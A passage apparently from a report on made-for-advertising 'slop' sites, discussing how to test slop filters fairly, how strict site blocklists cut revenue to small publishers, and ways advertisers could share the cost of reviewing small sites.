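An advertiser could test a slop filter fairly by switching it on for a random half of its campaigns and having a company other than the filter's vendor measure the slop in both halves. The vendor would find almost none in the filtered half, because it would be looking for the pages its filter had already removed.

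### The effect on small publishers

The strictest remedies can hurt sites that have done nothing wrong. An approved list of the 3,000 biggest sites would exclude about 41,000 of the 44,000 that the average advertiser used in 2023. Only 1 in 27 impressions on unknown domains was slop, so at the study's prices, an advertiser that stopped buying ads on all of those domains would withhold roughly $22 from other small sites for every dollar it withheld from slop.

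Even if the advertiser spends the money on other publishers, some of which employ reporters, a town's only news site still loses income when its ad money moves to a national newspaper.

Advertisers can also block fewer ads and advertise more with news publishers by replacing crude tools with more accurate ones. PPC Land reported that after Vodafone adopted DoubleVerify's brand-suitability tools, the share of its ads that filters blocked fell by 41%, and it spent the savings on more ads with news publishers. The result comes from one client of the company selling the tools, and it doesn't separate small publishers from large ones. The tools were also meant to avoid unsuitable subjects, not slop.

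Advertisers could also share the work of reviewing small sites. At two minutes a site and $40 an hour, checking 41,000 sites once would cost about $55,000. DeepSee estimates that the average benchmark advertiser spends only about $12,000 a quarter on slop, so it would not make sense for one advertiser to pay for the review alone. Split among the benchmark's 66 advertisers, the cost would be about $830 each. A trade body such as the ANA could organise the review, let rejected sites appeal, and repeat the checks when sites change hands.

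An advertiser doesn't have to wait for that. The shoe company could spend $9,500 of its $10,000 on approved sites and $500 on unlisted ones. At the rate TAG found on unknown domains, about $22 of that $500 would go to slop, or less than $3 if the company also used a good MFA list.
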